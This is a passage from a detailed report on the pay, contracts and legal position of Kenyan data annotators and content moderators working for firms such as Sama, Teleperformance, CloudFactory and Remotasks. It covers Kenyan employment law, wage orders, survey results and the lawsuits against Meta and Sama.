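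W4's file contained a signed offer letter, so W4 presumably knew the pay before starting work. But a worker who kept only the contract could not have used it to prove the salary. The Employment Act, in the version that Kenya Law publishes, lets an employer supply the written terms in instalments, but section 11 requires the main terms, including pay, to be in a single document. Sama's contract with W4 did not meet that rule. The offer letter is still good evidence of what Sama promised. In a dispute, section 16 lets the employment court decide which terms the employer should have written down and treat the worker as having received them in writing.

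The study does not explain the KSh 20,000 allowance. It was probably a payment for moving to Kenya, since both Sama files included work permits. TechCabal's *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators* (2022), which summarised an investigation by TIME, reported that Sama's foreign employees earned about KSh 60,000 a month before tax, including a monthly bonus for relocating from elsewhere in Africa. If the allowance was this bonus, a Kenyan in the same job would have earned a third less. But Sama also announced a raise of exactly KSh 20,000 for all its Facebook moderators in 2022, so it is unclear from the word "allowance" alone what the money was for or when Sama could stop paying it.

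Teleperformance's contracts describe the salaries as "inclusive of house allowance". Section 31 of the Act requires an employer to provide housing or pay extra towards rent unless the contract makes rent part of the salary, as this phrase does, so neither worker could claim a separate housing payment. Including housing also makes the salaries look better than they are next to the official minimum wages, which exclude it. The wage order adds 15% of the basic minimum for housing. On that ratio, KSh 36,000 is about KSh 31,300 in basic pay and KSh 4,700 for housing, and KSh 30,000 is about KSh 26,100 and KSh 3,900.

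### The bonus for "set targets"

Both firms offered a bonus of up to 20% of monthly gross salary for the "achievement of set targets". For the Teleperformance worker on KSh 36,000, the full bonus is KSh 7,200, which brings monthly pay to KSh 43,200. The next table shows hourly pay before tax, not counting unpaid overtime, based on 195 hours a month for a 45-hour week and 208 for a 48-hour week.

| Monthly pay | 45 hours a week | 48 hours a week |
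|---|---|---|
| No bonus, KSh 36,000 | KSh 185 an hour | KSh 173 an hour |
| Half the bonus, KSh 39,600 | KSh 203 an hour | KSh 190 an hour |
| Full bonus, KSh 43,200 | KSh 222 an hour | KSh 208 an hour |

Over a year, the full bonus adds KSh 86,400, or 2.4 months' salary. Someone comparing this job with one that paid a fixed KSh 40,000 a month could not have told from the contract which paid more.

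At Sama even the maximum is uncertain. It is KSh 8,000 if the 20% applies only to the KSh 40,000 salary, and KSh 12,000 if it also applies to the allowance. The Act defines basic salary as gross salary without allowances, which implies that gross salary includes them and supports the higher figure.

Some workers in the contract study said they never received a bonus despite meeting their targets. Others received small amounts with no explanation and never saw the scores behind these decisions. One Sama moderator received an annual salary review letter with a performance rating of 0 and a raise of KSh 1,400, about 3.5% of the base salary. The zero could mean the worst possible rating or no rating at all, and the raise fits the second explanation better. The study does not record how many workers missed out on bonuses or at which firm, and it includes no reply from either company.

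More recent accounts describe software scores as the basis for bonuses. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) quotes Vivian, a former employee of a large American outsourcing firm in Nairobi, as saying that small drops in productivity or disagreements with automated quality checks could affect bonuses and shifts. Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, said the system required quick yes-or-no decisions on ambiguous posts about the war there, and that the difficulty of the material lowered reviewers' ratings and bonuses. These are a few anonymous accounts, and the article does not name the firm. But Aman's example shows why workers would want to know whether a target allows for harder material, as well as how many items they must review. If the target makes no such allowance, a moderator in a conflict-related queue is less likely to earn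 the bonus than a colleague who checks spam.

An outsourcing firm can reasonably argue against writing targets into a contract, since the client may change the work several times a year. The firm could still name the measures, who decides, and the date by which workers will learn the result. Section 10 requires employers to state the pay and "the method of calculating that remuneration", and the Act defines remuneration as all payments arising from the job. On this wording, a bonus clause without a method is incomplete. The firm could reply that the bonus was discretionary, but the phrase "achievement of set targets" suggests that a worker who met the targets had earned it.

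Sama's 2025 system bases daily targets on average team performance. In most teams, some people will fall below the average even if everyone works hard. Fairwork does not report whether Sama's annotators receive bonuses under this system. If they do, annotators would need to know whether earning a bonus requires meeting the team average or only coming close to it.

Firms can also vary bonuses in ways they cannot vary salaries. Section 19 of the Act lists the deductions an employer may make from wages, such as a day's pay for a day's unauthorised absence. Missing a target is not on the list, so a firm cannot cut a KSh 36,000 salary because of low accuracy. It can withhold a KSh 7,200 bonus for that reason if the worker has not already earned it under the contract.

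### Payslips

Section 20 of the Act requires employers to give workers a written pay statement at or before each payment of wages. The statement must show the gross pay and the deductions with their purposes. If the employer pays parts of the net amount in different ways, the statement must also show the amount paid by each method. A worker who does not get a statement can complain to a labour officer, and the employer faces the same maximum penalties as for withholding the written terms of employment.

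The duty to issue payslips does not cover casual employees, people on piece or task rates, or anyone employed for six months or less. The Teleperformance worker with a one-year appointment letter was legally entitled to payslips, but the worker with a three-month contract was not. Faith, the Sama annotator on successive six-month contracts, is also excluded if each contract counts separately, though an employee with a series of short contracts could argue that they form one longer engagement. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 20 of the 63 people who gave their contract length reported terms of up to six months. It is still worth asking for payslips in these cases because firms can issue them voluntarily, as Teleperformance evidently did for the worker on three months.

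Teleperformance's former staff could not open or download their payslips, but it is doubtful that this breached section 20. A payslip that an employee can open on payday may satisfy the rule, and the section does not require employers to give former staff continued access to the system. Current employees at firms with online systems would benefit from saving each payslip when it appears, because bank statements show only the net amount.

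A payslip may not settle a dispute over a bonus either. Section 20 requires the employer to state a single gross figure, but not to list overtime and bonuses separately or show hours worked. To prove that a firm withheld a bonus, a moderator would need the month's targets, their own results and the payslip. The contracts did not contain the targets, and Teleperformance may already have deleted the appraisals of someone who left more than a year ago.

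### Reported pay before 2025

Most published pay figures for named clients come from work that Sama has since stopped doing, so they are a poor guide to what a firm would offer now. Many are also hourly and after tax, while the contracts give monthly salaries before tax.

TIME's investigation in February 2022 found that some of Sama's Facebook moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Foreign moderators took home about $2.20 an hour, or $440 a month for a 45-hour week, at least partly because they received a relocation bonus. Sama employees protested over their conditions in 2019, and TechCabal reports that they gave up without a pay increase. Sama denied that any strike or labour action took place.

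After the 2022 investigation, Sama told its moderators that each would receive an extra KSh 20,000 a month. People at the meeting told TIME that this would bring the take-home pay of the lowest-paid to about KSh 50,000 a month, or $2.20 an hour for a nine-hour day. Sama also promised a yearly retention bonus of one month's salary, which would have been much easier to check than the bonus in the contracts because it depended on staying with the company rather than on a score.

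Annotators who read disturbing text for OpenAI earned less. In January 2023, TIME reported from payslips and internal documents that the annotators took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* reproduces the finding. 60 Minutes later reported that Sama had agreed a rate of $12.50 an hour with OpenAI, while workers received about $2. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* describes the $12.50 as pay promised to workers, but it may have been the price of the service, which would also have had to cover managers, offices, taxes and profit. Either way, workers received about 16% of the hourly rate. They could not have learned this from their employment contracts, because the client's price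 appears only in the agreement between the client and the firm.

Majorel moderated TikTok content in Nairobi in 2022 and 2023. The closest evidence on pay for this work is the two Teleperformance salaries of KSh 30,000 and KSh 36,000. Tighanimine and colleagues do not date these salaries, but they are probably from 2022 or 2023, because the contract study included the union members who had worked for Majorel, and Pidoux and colleagues report that those members had left by 2023. The salaries also roughly match the union survey, in which seven of the eight Majorel workers who gave their pay earned between $251 and $500 a month. Some of those eight may not have worked on TikTok, because Majorel also moderated for Meta from 2023.

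Across all the firms in the survey, 58 people answered the question about monthly pay:

| Monthly pay | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Under $100 | 5 |
| $100–250 | 8 |
| $251–500 | 34 |
| $501–1,000 | 9 |
| Preferred not to answer | 2 |

Pidoux and colleagues write that 42 people, or 72%, earned $500 or less. The first three rows add up to 47 people, or 81%. The paper seems to have left out the five people who earned less than $100, so its figure understates how common low pay was.

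All nine people in the highest band had worked for Sama, where the foreign moderators' pay of KSh 60,000 was worth about $528 in 2022. The lowest earners had also worked there. Even a general labourer's minimum wage in Nairobi was worth about $125 a month in 2025, so the five people who earned less than $100 may have worked part-time, worked through a platform or spent only a few weeks on a training contract. Both CloudFactory workers who answered earned less than $250, but two answers are too few to judge that firm.

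Low pay was the most common complaint in the survey, chosen by 56 of the 63 people who answered the question about challenges. Workers could be dissatisfied with pay well above the legal minimum, so these complaints do not show whether a firm paid anyone less than the law requires.

### Sama's 2025 salary floor and the living wage

In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, from KSh 30,120 to KSh 30,805 (about $238). For an annotator on a 45-hour week, the new minimum is about KSh 158 an hour before tax. In early 2022 the lowest-paid Facebook moderators took home $1.50 an hour after tax, or about KSh 170. The jobs differ, and the lowest salary is not typical pay, but the comparison does not show an improvement in Sama's lowest pay.

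Sama says that it sets salaries using the Anker method, which estimates a living wage by adding up what a family needs for a basic but decent life, including food and housing, and dividing the cost among the family's earners. In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama its living-wage point after the company committed to paying every worker a living wage calculated this way. In 2025 Fairwork examined the calculation and withheld the point because Sama had left dependants out of the cost of food.

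Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding dependants, which makes a large difference in poorer households, where food is usually the biggest expense. If food costs the same for each person in a family of two adults and two children, and both adults work full time, each has to pay for two people's food, twice what the calculation allows. If only one adult works, that person has to pay for four people's food.

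Fairwork does not report why Sama left dependants out. The method Sama claims to follow includes families, and even if most of its employees are young and have no children, they may still be supporting parents or younger siblings. Sama could have described its pay floor as enough for a single adult, a more modest claim that would have been easier to defend.

Fairwork concluded that Sama's pay floor was below independent living-wage estimates that include dependants. Sama had therefore not shown that it paid a living wage, but Fairwork does not give the estimates, so readers cannot work out the size of the shortfall. Michael, the worker who had been at Sama since 2021, said that a recent raise had not kept up with the cost of living and that he had to borrow money to cover his needs. His account supports Fairwork's conclusion, though his debts could have other causes.

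### Whether a minimum wage covers the work

Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama's workers in Kenya earned more than the legal minimum wage. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) stated that data work in Kenya "does not fall under any minimum wage coverage". Both statements can be correct, because Kenya's general wage order applies to nearly all employees but sets minimum pay by occupation and does not list annotators or moderators.

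Paragraph 3 of the order, which Kenya Law publishes, requires the employer to find the rate for the employee's occupation in a schedule. If the job isn't listed, this could mean either that the employer must use the closest listed occupation or that the employee has rights to overtime pay and rest days but no minimum salary. The first reading fits better with an order that covers "all employees", since the second would let a firm set any salary for jobs invented after 1982. Neither Fairwork nor WageIndicator cites a court ruling on the question.

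WageIndicator's statement is also literally true of some of its survey respondents, who were self-employed or worked through platforms, because the order protects only employees. WageIndicator also compared respondents' earnings with the minimum for similar jobs, which is close to what the second reading would require.

If the minimum wage depends on the closest listed occupation, a firm could argue that office-based annotators and moderators are junior clerks, who have a lower minimum than general clerks. The order defines a junior clerk as someone who does miscellaneous clerical tasks under supervision, but it does not define a general clerk. Workers could argue for the higher rate because their jobs call for independent judgement or specialised knowledge, as Sama's own "scope of work" document did. Teleperformance's customer service representatives could also argue for that rate because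 the schedule lists telephone operators on the same line as general clerks.

The first column of figures below uses *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2024* from Kenya's Ministry of Labour, which was in force when Sama set its pay floor. The second uses the order that the Kenya Gazette published in May 2026. Both show monthly rates for Nairobi, including the 15% housing allowance.

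| Occupation | From November 2024 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General labourer | KSh 18,531 | KSh 20,755 |
| Junior clerk | KSh 23,976 | KSh 26,853 |
| General clerk or telephone operator | KSh 28,541 | KSh 31,966 |

Fairwork does not state which occupation it used, but its conclusion holds for all of them. Sama's pay floor of KSh 30,805 was at least KSh 2,264 above each 2024 rate, even if the floor already included housing.

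That margin disappeared for general clerks in May 2026. If Sama's floor included housing and stayed the same, an annotator classed as a general clerk would have earned KSh 1,161 a month less than the minimum, while one classed as a junior clerk would still have earned more than the minimum. If the floor did not include housing, it was above the basic general clerk's rate of KSh 27,796.51, but Sama also owed a housing allowance. Annotators who remained at Sama after its April redundancies can check their contracts for a housing clause. The government published the new rates on 29 May and backdated them to 1 May, so any shortfall began on 1 May.

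The 2026 increase also caused a dispute about who should receive it. Radio Generation's *Labour Ministry finalises new wage orders following Ruto's Labour Day pledge* reports that the trade union leader Francis Atwoli called it a general pay rise for employees at all salary levels. The Federation of Kenya Employers replied that such increases have traditionally applied only to statutory minimum wages and do not automatically change negotiated salaries. The minimum rates rose by 12%, so on Atwoli's view Sama's lowest salary should have risen to about KSh 34,500. The order supports the employers' view because it changes only the minimum wages. If the general clerk's rate applied and the salary included housing, an annotator on Sama's lowest salary could therefore use the order to claim the KSh 1,161 difference, but not the full 12%.

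## Annotators on casual contracts or none

Annotators without an ordinary contract may struggle to show that they are employees, and may therefore struggle to claim the minimum wage or overtime pay. Some work in the Nairobi offices of outsourcing firms on terms that last days or weeks. Others take tasks from a website or a WhatsApp group, sometimes without learning the name of the company behind it.

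### Short engagements inside the firms

Sama's training contracts last ten days at most. Until the 2025 assessment, the template let the firm extend them verbally, which created an at-will contract that either side could end at any time. A trainee still working on day 11 might therefore have had no document giving an end date or notice period. Sama deleted the clause, and Fairwork recorded that this brought the template into line with the firm's practice of putting every extension in writing.

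Sama also rewrote its casual contracts to state which country's law governed them, but did not extend its paid leave and health insurance to casual workers. Fairwork does not report how many casual workers Sama had or how long they stayed.

Seven people in the union questionnaire, 11% of those who answered, reported having no contract, and most of them were probably moderators. Some may have signed a contract but never received a copy, as happened to former moderators in the contract study. Others may have worked through online platforms, since respondents to Pidoux and colleagues who ticked "Other" as their employer named Upwork and Remotasks.

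In CBS News' 2024 report *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, Kenyan civil rights activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa said that some contracts lasted only a few days, while others were weekly or monthly. She did not name the firms or estimate how many people had such terms. Her account is consistent with the one-month contracts that Fairwork's researchers found at Sama the year before.

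Former Sama workers told CBS News that the firm pushed them to finish faster than its clients required, and that if they completed a six-month contract in three months, they could lose the other three months' pay. Sama denied pushing them. "Six-month contract" could mean the worker's own contract or the client's project. If the worker's contract ran for six months, ending it after three would be a dismissal or a redundancy, with notice and other duties for the employer. If only the project was due to last six months, the worker may not have been promised work for the full period.

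Ephantus Kanyugi, who later helped to found the Data Labelers Association, worked at CloudFactory until shortly after he discovered Remotasks in 2020. He told Arets, in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, that the company at the time divided its annotators into regular employees and freelancers. Regular employees, he said, had insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave. Freelancers, including Kanyugi, were paid only for the hours they worked and had no guarantee that they could return after illness or leave.

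Kanyugi earned about KSh 20,000 a month, then worth about $180, and spent about $80 of it on travel, leaving roughly $100, or 56% of his pay. The account is one worker's memory of terms from several years ago, and the interview includes no reply from CloudFactory.

CloudFactory's terms seem to have improved since then. Kanyugi said in 2025 that the company was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. In June 2026 WageIndicator reported that it was offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, and attributed this to the association's campaigning. The report does not mention pay or renewal, or whether annotators on older projects could switch to the new terms.

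An annotator on one of the new contracts should have the terms in writing, because the Employment Act requires this for contracts of three months or more. Neither contract length is long enough to give annotators a legal right to payslips.

At least one recent CloudFactory job had a shorter contract. CloudFactory's *Associate Linguist*, an advertisement for work in Kenya and the Philippines, offered one month with a possible extension "based on the project demands". Recruits in Kenya would work from 4 p.m. to midnight during training, to match a team in the United States, and could then move to daytime hours. A listing for the same job, CloudFactory's *Associate Linguist* (2026), is dated 12 March, about three months before WageIndicator described the longer contracts.

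The job involved diagramming English sentences, extracting claims from text and checking labels. FindMyRemote's *Associate Linguist* advertised it as a "Contractor" position, while the March listing called it full-time. Both could be accurate, since "contractor" describes legal status and "full-time" describes hours. An applicant would still want to confirm before starting whether they would be a contractor, because a contractor could work eight hours a night without any right to overtime pay.

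CloudFactory's *Research & Sourcing Specialist (part-time, 3 months contract)* shows that the company uses three-month terms in Kenya, but the job was evening research and did not involve annotation.

### When the law converts casual work

The Employment Act uses "casual" more narrowly than outsourcing firms do. A judgment on Kenya Law quotes the Act's definition of a casual employee as someone paid at the end of each day and engaged for no more than 24 hours at a time. Either side can end the employment at the end of any day without notice, according to Kenya Law's *Migwi v Amboseli Court Limited* (2022). A trainee's ten-day contract at Sama was therefore probably a fixed-term contract, whatever the firm called it.

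Section 37 of the Act stops employers from keeping people on daily terms indefinitely. Mutua, in *Conversion of Casual Employment to Term Contract*, sets out two ways for a casual worker to qualify:

- The worker has put in continuous working days that add up to at least a month.
- The work cannot reasonably be completed within three months.

An annotator hired by the day for a project expected to last a year could claim conversion after a month of continuous work, or perhaps much sooner under the three-month test. The firm might reply that each batch of images is a separate one-day job. The annotator could then point to the project's name and expected end date, or to messages showing that the same task continued from week to week.

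Once section 37 applies, the law treats the worker as having a contract with monthly pay, so a firm that wants to end it must give 28 days' notice or pay instead. According to the *Migwi* judgment, this conversion gives workers the safeguards that regular employees ordinarily have. But in a case reported by Kenya Law (2024), the trial judge rejected the argument that a month of continuous work makes someone a permanent and pensionable employee.

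The 2026 Court of Appeal ruling on Embu County's health workers went further, but on broader facts. According to Oraro, the court held that section 37(1) protected the staff the county called casual, because they had worked continuously for at least a month on duties with no foreseeable end. An annotator with two months of daily work could use the same reasoning, but would have a much weaker claim to a permanent job than Embu's long-serving staff.

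Gaps between working days can defeat a claim that a casual job has converted under section 37. In Kenya Law's *Rashid Mazuri Ramadhani & 10 others v Doshi & Company (Hardware) Limited* (2018), the trial judge had found that workers who took turns, two days a week, never worked continuously, so their jobs did not convert. An annotator called in only when there is a backlog would face the same objection. By contrast, in another case on Kenya Law, which quotes the definition of casual work, the judge applied section 37 to a man with more than two years of continuous work. A personal record of every day worked would help a worker who expects a dispute, since the firm controls the attendance system and may delete its data.

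People on repeated one-month contracts fall outside the definition of casual work, but they can still use the argument about successive contracts that succeeded for Embu's workers. The Standard's *How repeated short-term contracts breach employees' rights* describes a growing number of rulings that apply section 37 to short-term engagements.

### Task work on Remotasks

Scale AI's platform Remotasks paid people in Kenya by the task. They signed up online, chose work and did it from home. The work had no stated weekly hours or end date, and workers could tell little about their likely daily pay from an advertised rate.

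Kanyugi at first made $10 to $20 an hour on Remotasks, where he worked eight hours a day after an eight-hour shift at CloudFactory. He then left CloudFactory and spent 16 hours a day on Remotasks. As more people joined, the pay per project fell, until he earned $2 for three hours of work, or about 67 cents an hour. The tasks also became more complicated.

Rejected work reduced pay further. According to Kanyugi, the company could refuse to pay for a task if the worker took too long or annotated a single image incorrectly. A worker who completed five of those three-hour jobs and had one rejected would earn $8 for 15 hours, or 53 cents an hour. Platform workers can estimate their hourly pay by dividing the money they receive by all the time they spend, including time on rejected tasks, training and waiting.

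Kanyugi also told CBS News that Remotasks would close accounts the day before payday, claiming the worker had violated a policy. Workers said they had no way to complain. The company replied that it had paid for all work "in line with our community guidelines". This does not settle the dispute, because the company decided who had broken the guidelines. A worker would need a record of the completed tasks and the message closing the account to challenge that decision.

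Many workers lost the chance to collect such records in March 2024, when Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out. Workers had begun to complain publicly around that time. CBS News does not report an explanation from the company, so it is unclear whether the complaints caused the shutdown.

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines, and includes a Kenyan case study on Remotasks. Altiorem's summary of the case study, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, describes workers who had no social protection or job security, were dismissed abruptly, and were forced to work unpaid overtime to meet client targets they could not see. The interviews took place between August and October 2024, after Remotasks had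 shut down, so people were probably describing work that had already ended. Scale AI sent Equidem a response dated 24 April 2025.

Someone paid by the task does not fit the Act's definition of a casual employee, which requires daily pay. Section 37 would therefore be of little use to a Remotasks worker, who would first have to persuade a court that the platform was an employer. Forced overtime, hidden targets, and the tracking software and compulsory webcam that Kanyugi described would help the worker's case, because they suggest that the company controlled how people worked. Scale AI could counter that workers were free to choose tasks and hold other jobs, as Kanyugi did.

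Even a worker who won that argument might have trouble collecting the money. Pidoux and colleagues found that some companies, including Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African labellers remotely without opening local offices. Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that, according to gig workers' leaders, a bill now before Kenya's National Assembly would shield foreign technology firms. If so, claims could become harder still.

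### Video labelling through WhatsApp

In the Rest of World report *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, Dosunmu and Waithira (2025) describe a worker named Ken labelling videos in Nairobi at three in the morning. He had watched clips of a beach and a yoga pose several times each to decide whether they were in slow motion.

According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarises the report, middlemen recruit such workers through Google Forms, organise them in WhatsApp groups and pay them through the mobile money service M-Pesa. The workers Rest of World interviewed, many of them students, had no formal contracts or benefits and often did not know which company they were working for.

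Applicants first do a simulation that may require them to classify 20,000 clips a day with 90% accuracy. The whole team can lose the work if the quota is missed. The regular workload is 26,000 videos per person per day, or about 1.7 seconds per video in a 12-hour shift. Nobody could watch every clip several times, as Ken did, and still meet that quota.

Shifts lasted up to 12 hours, and pay could be as low as KSh 700 (about $5.42). A worker paid KSh 700 for a 12-hour shift would earn about KSh 58 an hour. The lowest Nairobi minimum wage at the time, for a general labourer, was KSh 18,531 a month including housing, or about KSh 82 an hour over the wage order's 225-hour month. Working 26 of these 12-hour shifts would bring in KSh 18,200 for 312 hours, which is less than the monthly minimum for far more hours than the order allows in day work. A worker paid KSh 700 for eight hours would earn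 about KSh 88 an hour, slightly more than the labourer's rate, so workers can check their pay against the minimum only if they record their hours as well as their payments.

Kenya's Employment Act deals with oral as well as written contracts, according to the section 8 entry in the contents of the National Council for Law Reporting's *The Employment Act* (2007). The Decoder's statement that Kenya's labour laws provide no safety net for these workers is therefore too strong. Workers whom a middleman hires one shift at a time and pays daily may be casual employees in the strict legal sense, and section 37 could apply to them after a month of continuous work.

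The bigger obstacle is finding the employer. M-Pesa records can identify who sent the money, and the daily performance rankings posted in the WhatsApp groups can help prove that a person worked there. But these records may lead only to a middleman with little money, not to the Chinese company that ordered the labels. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that such supply chains make accountability almost impossible. The Decoder's summary includes no response from any of the companies.

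### The 2026 pay survey

WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers during the layoffs that followed Meta's break with Sama, and published preliminary results on 5 June 2026. They received 57 completed responses from people who worked for platforms or outsourcing firms. Respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. The association reached people through its own channels, according to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*.

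| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the previous month | KSh 21,850 | KSh 26,107 |
| Earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Earned at least the Living Tariff | None | About two in ten |

Women earned 16% less than men over the month, but they were more likely to earn at least the minimum wage. Differences in working time probably explain this. WageIndicator adjusted the minimum wage comparison for hours but not the monthly averages, and some men reported very long hours. The results therefore do not show that women earned less per hour. However, Joan Kinyua, the association's president, described a large pay gap between women and men for high-quality work. With only 57 respondents, a few people could account for much of either difference.

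Although 94% of women reached the minimum wage for similar jobs, women's average earnings of KSh 21,850 were less than a full month's minimum for a junior clerk in Nairobi. Many women must have worked less than full time, or WageIndicator must have compared them with a lower-paid occupation. The average covers only the respondent's main platform or firm, so it understates the income of people with several jobs. Kanyugi said that one worker had three jobs and still earned less than $300 a month.

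The Living Tariff is WageIndicator's estimate of what self-employed people need to charge to cover their living and work costs. People who annotate at home pay for their own electricity and internet, which an employer normally covers for office workers. This is why most respondents could earn the minimum wage and still fall short of the tariff.

Unpaid work also lowered hourly earnings. Women did an average of 20 unpaid hours in the month, and 28% of men had spent unpaid time dealing with potential clients, doing administrative tasks or training. A woman with average earnings who did 195 paid hours, equivalent to a 45-hour week, would earn KSh 112 per paid hour. Including the 20 unpaid hours, she would earn KSh 102 an hour, 9% less.

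Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or nearly 53 a week. An employee, unlike a self-employed worker, could claim overtime pay for some of those hours. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting.

The survey's timing makes its results more representative of a crisis than of an ordinary month. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, and WageIndicator acknowledged that the layoffs may have raised that figure. The layoffs could also have reduced earnings in the month surveyed or pushed more people to look for tasks on several platforms at once.

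WageIndicator has promised an online dashboard and a full research report. The preliminary results combine people who work for outsourcing firms with people who find tasks on platforms, so readers cannot tell from them which arrangement pays an annotator better. Separate figures for each group, including paid and unpaid hours, would allow that comparison.

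## Ways to enforce or change the terms

A video labeller recruited through WhatsApp may never be able to identify an employer to sue. Former Sama staff know who theirs was, and more than 200 have gone to court. The oldest case is over four years old, but none has gone to trial yet. Lawmakers, assessors, clients and workers' organisations have tried to change the terms in other ways.

### The lawsuits

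| Case | Who sued whom | Disputed terms | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 petition | Daniel Motaung against Sama and Meta | Irregular pay, mental health support, union activity | In April 2026 the court refused to dismiss the amended petition |
| 2023 petition | More than 180 former moderators against Meta, Sama and Majorel | Redundancy, pay, medical cover, an alleged hiring ban at Majorel | In April 2026 the court summoned witnesses, and a hearing date was still to come |
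| 2026 claim | 30 former workers against Meta and Sama | Non-disclosure agreement, longer shifts, redundancy | The workers had filed their claim by August 2026 |

Meta's first defence in the two older cases was that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it is based in the United States and Ireland and did not employ the moderators. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, a judge rejected this in Motaung's case in February 2023, partly because Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya. In the moderators' case, another judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. (Nothias's headings put the moderators' case under the name of Motaung's petition, and give its real name, *Arendse v Meta Platforms*, to a separate case about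 hate speech in Ethiopia.)

The appeal ruling allows the workers to pursue Meta in Kenya but does not establish that Meta owes them anything. The "true employer" finding came before any trial, so the trial judge could disagree with it after hearing the evidence.

The moderators won their most useful orders in 2023, early in the case. The court suspended the redundancies, ordered Sama to pay wages, and told Meta to provide medical and psychological care. *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (Mc Laughlin, 2023) reports that the court also ordered the government to review employment law for digital work, although the ministries had taken no part in the hearing.

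Those orders were hard to enforce. The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages, but in December 2023 the judge refused, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, 2023). A company that can show it thought its conduct was lawful may therefore escape punishment even when workers remain unpaid.

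The parties also agreed to mediation in August 2023, with former chief justice Willy Mutunga as mediator and 21 days to settle, but the talks collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time, while lawyers for Meta and Sama told the court they thought the talks were making good progress, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023).

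In late 2024, TIME expected both cases to go to trial in 2025. Instead, the employment court postponed a ruling in February 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The court issued that ruling in April. *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) reports that the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination on a sworn statement. The petitioners dispute O'Hanlon's claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. People who gave statements for Sama and for the workplace safety authorities must also appear.

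The cross-examination matters because the case against Meta depends largely on how much control it had. If Meta chose who worked, set the targets and watched the screens, its argument that it merely bought a service is weaker. Grace, the Sama annotator, described this kind of tracking by Meta, but in annotation work done years after the moderators had left.

#### Claims about contract terms

Much of the two older cases concerns trafficking, forced labour and psychological harm. The claims most closely related to the contract terms concern pay, medical cover and the end of employment.

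The moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in other countries earned $18 to $20, according to The Standard's *Kenyans working for Facebook paid far less than others, court told*. Their pay claim probably depends on the court treating Meta as the employer of both groups, since Sama did not set wages in Europe or the United States. Even then, Meta could point to differences in living costs.

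Muthoni reports that the moderators put their medical cover at about KSh 50,000 or KSh 75,000 per person and complained that it did not include dedicated psychiatrists. They also argue, in a petition quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Sacked Facebook moderators in Kenya sue Meta*, that Sama gave "no genuine nor justifiable reason" for the redundancy.

All three companies deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. Sama has also said it always followed Kenyan law, and Majorel said in 2023 that it does not comment on active litigation, as Bizcommunity reported. Meta declined to comment on the contempt ruling.

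The amount the moderators are claiming is uncertain. The Associated Press, in a report that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre carries, put it at $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Nothias gives $1.6 billion as the restitution fund sought in the Ethiopian hate speech case, so the press may have confused the two cases.

#### The 2026 claim

According to their statements, much of the work done by the 30 workers who sued in 2026 was annotation, including labelling and transcribing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, though they are often described as moderators. They want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreement void. A judgment in their favour could also help former staff who have their contracts but are afraid to show them to anyone.

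One of the 30, whom the court papers call MAE, says that when he protested about being given only sexual material to label, Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. The workers also filed an exit form that binds them to secrecy for five years and a March 2026 message telling staff not to speak to journalists. Sama's managers said the work for Meta required confidentiality. The court could accept that reason for keeping users' footage secret but reject it for workers' own hours and pay.

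The claim also concerns hours. A worker called DHM says Sama lengthened shifts from eight hours to nine. The filed documents show a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being, which rose by 14 January 2026 to eight hours and 26 minutes with a 30-minute break. If the breaks came on top of the work, the two shifts lasted about 8 hours 14 minutes and 8 hours 56 minutes, which fits DHM's account. (Muthoni's article dates the change to June 2026, which is after the April redundancies and is probably a mistake.)

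On those figures, working time rose by 86 minutes a day, or about 20%. The new schedule would total 42 hours and 10 minutes over a five-day week, below the 45 hours in the Sama contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered, so it was probably lawful in itself. The workers would have a stronger argument if their own contracts promised shorter hours, or if Sama changed the hours without the written statement that the Employment Act requires.

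Muthoni reports that they are asking for KSh 3.6 billion in total and KSh 100 million each. Thirty people would receive KSh 3 billion at that rate, so one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, the claim is far larger than ordinary employment law provides for. The maximum compensation for unfair dismissal is 12 months' pay, and KSh 100 million is about 270 times that for someone on Sama's lowest salary. To win that much, the workers would need the court to find serious violations of their constitutional rights and award very large damages for them.

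Muthoni's article includes no reply from Meta or Sama to the new claim.

#### Suing for wages alone

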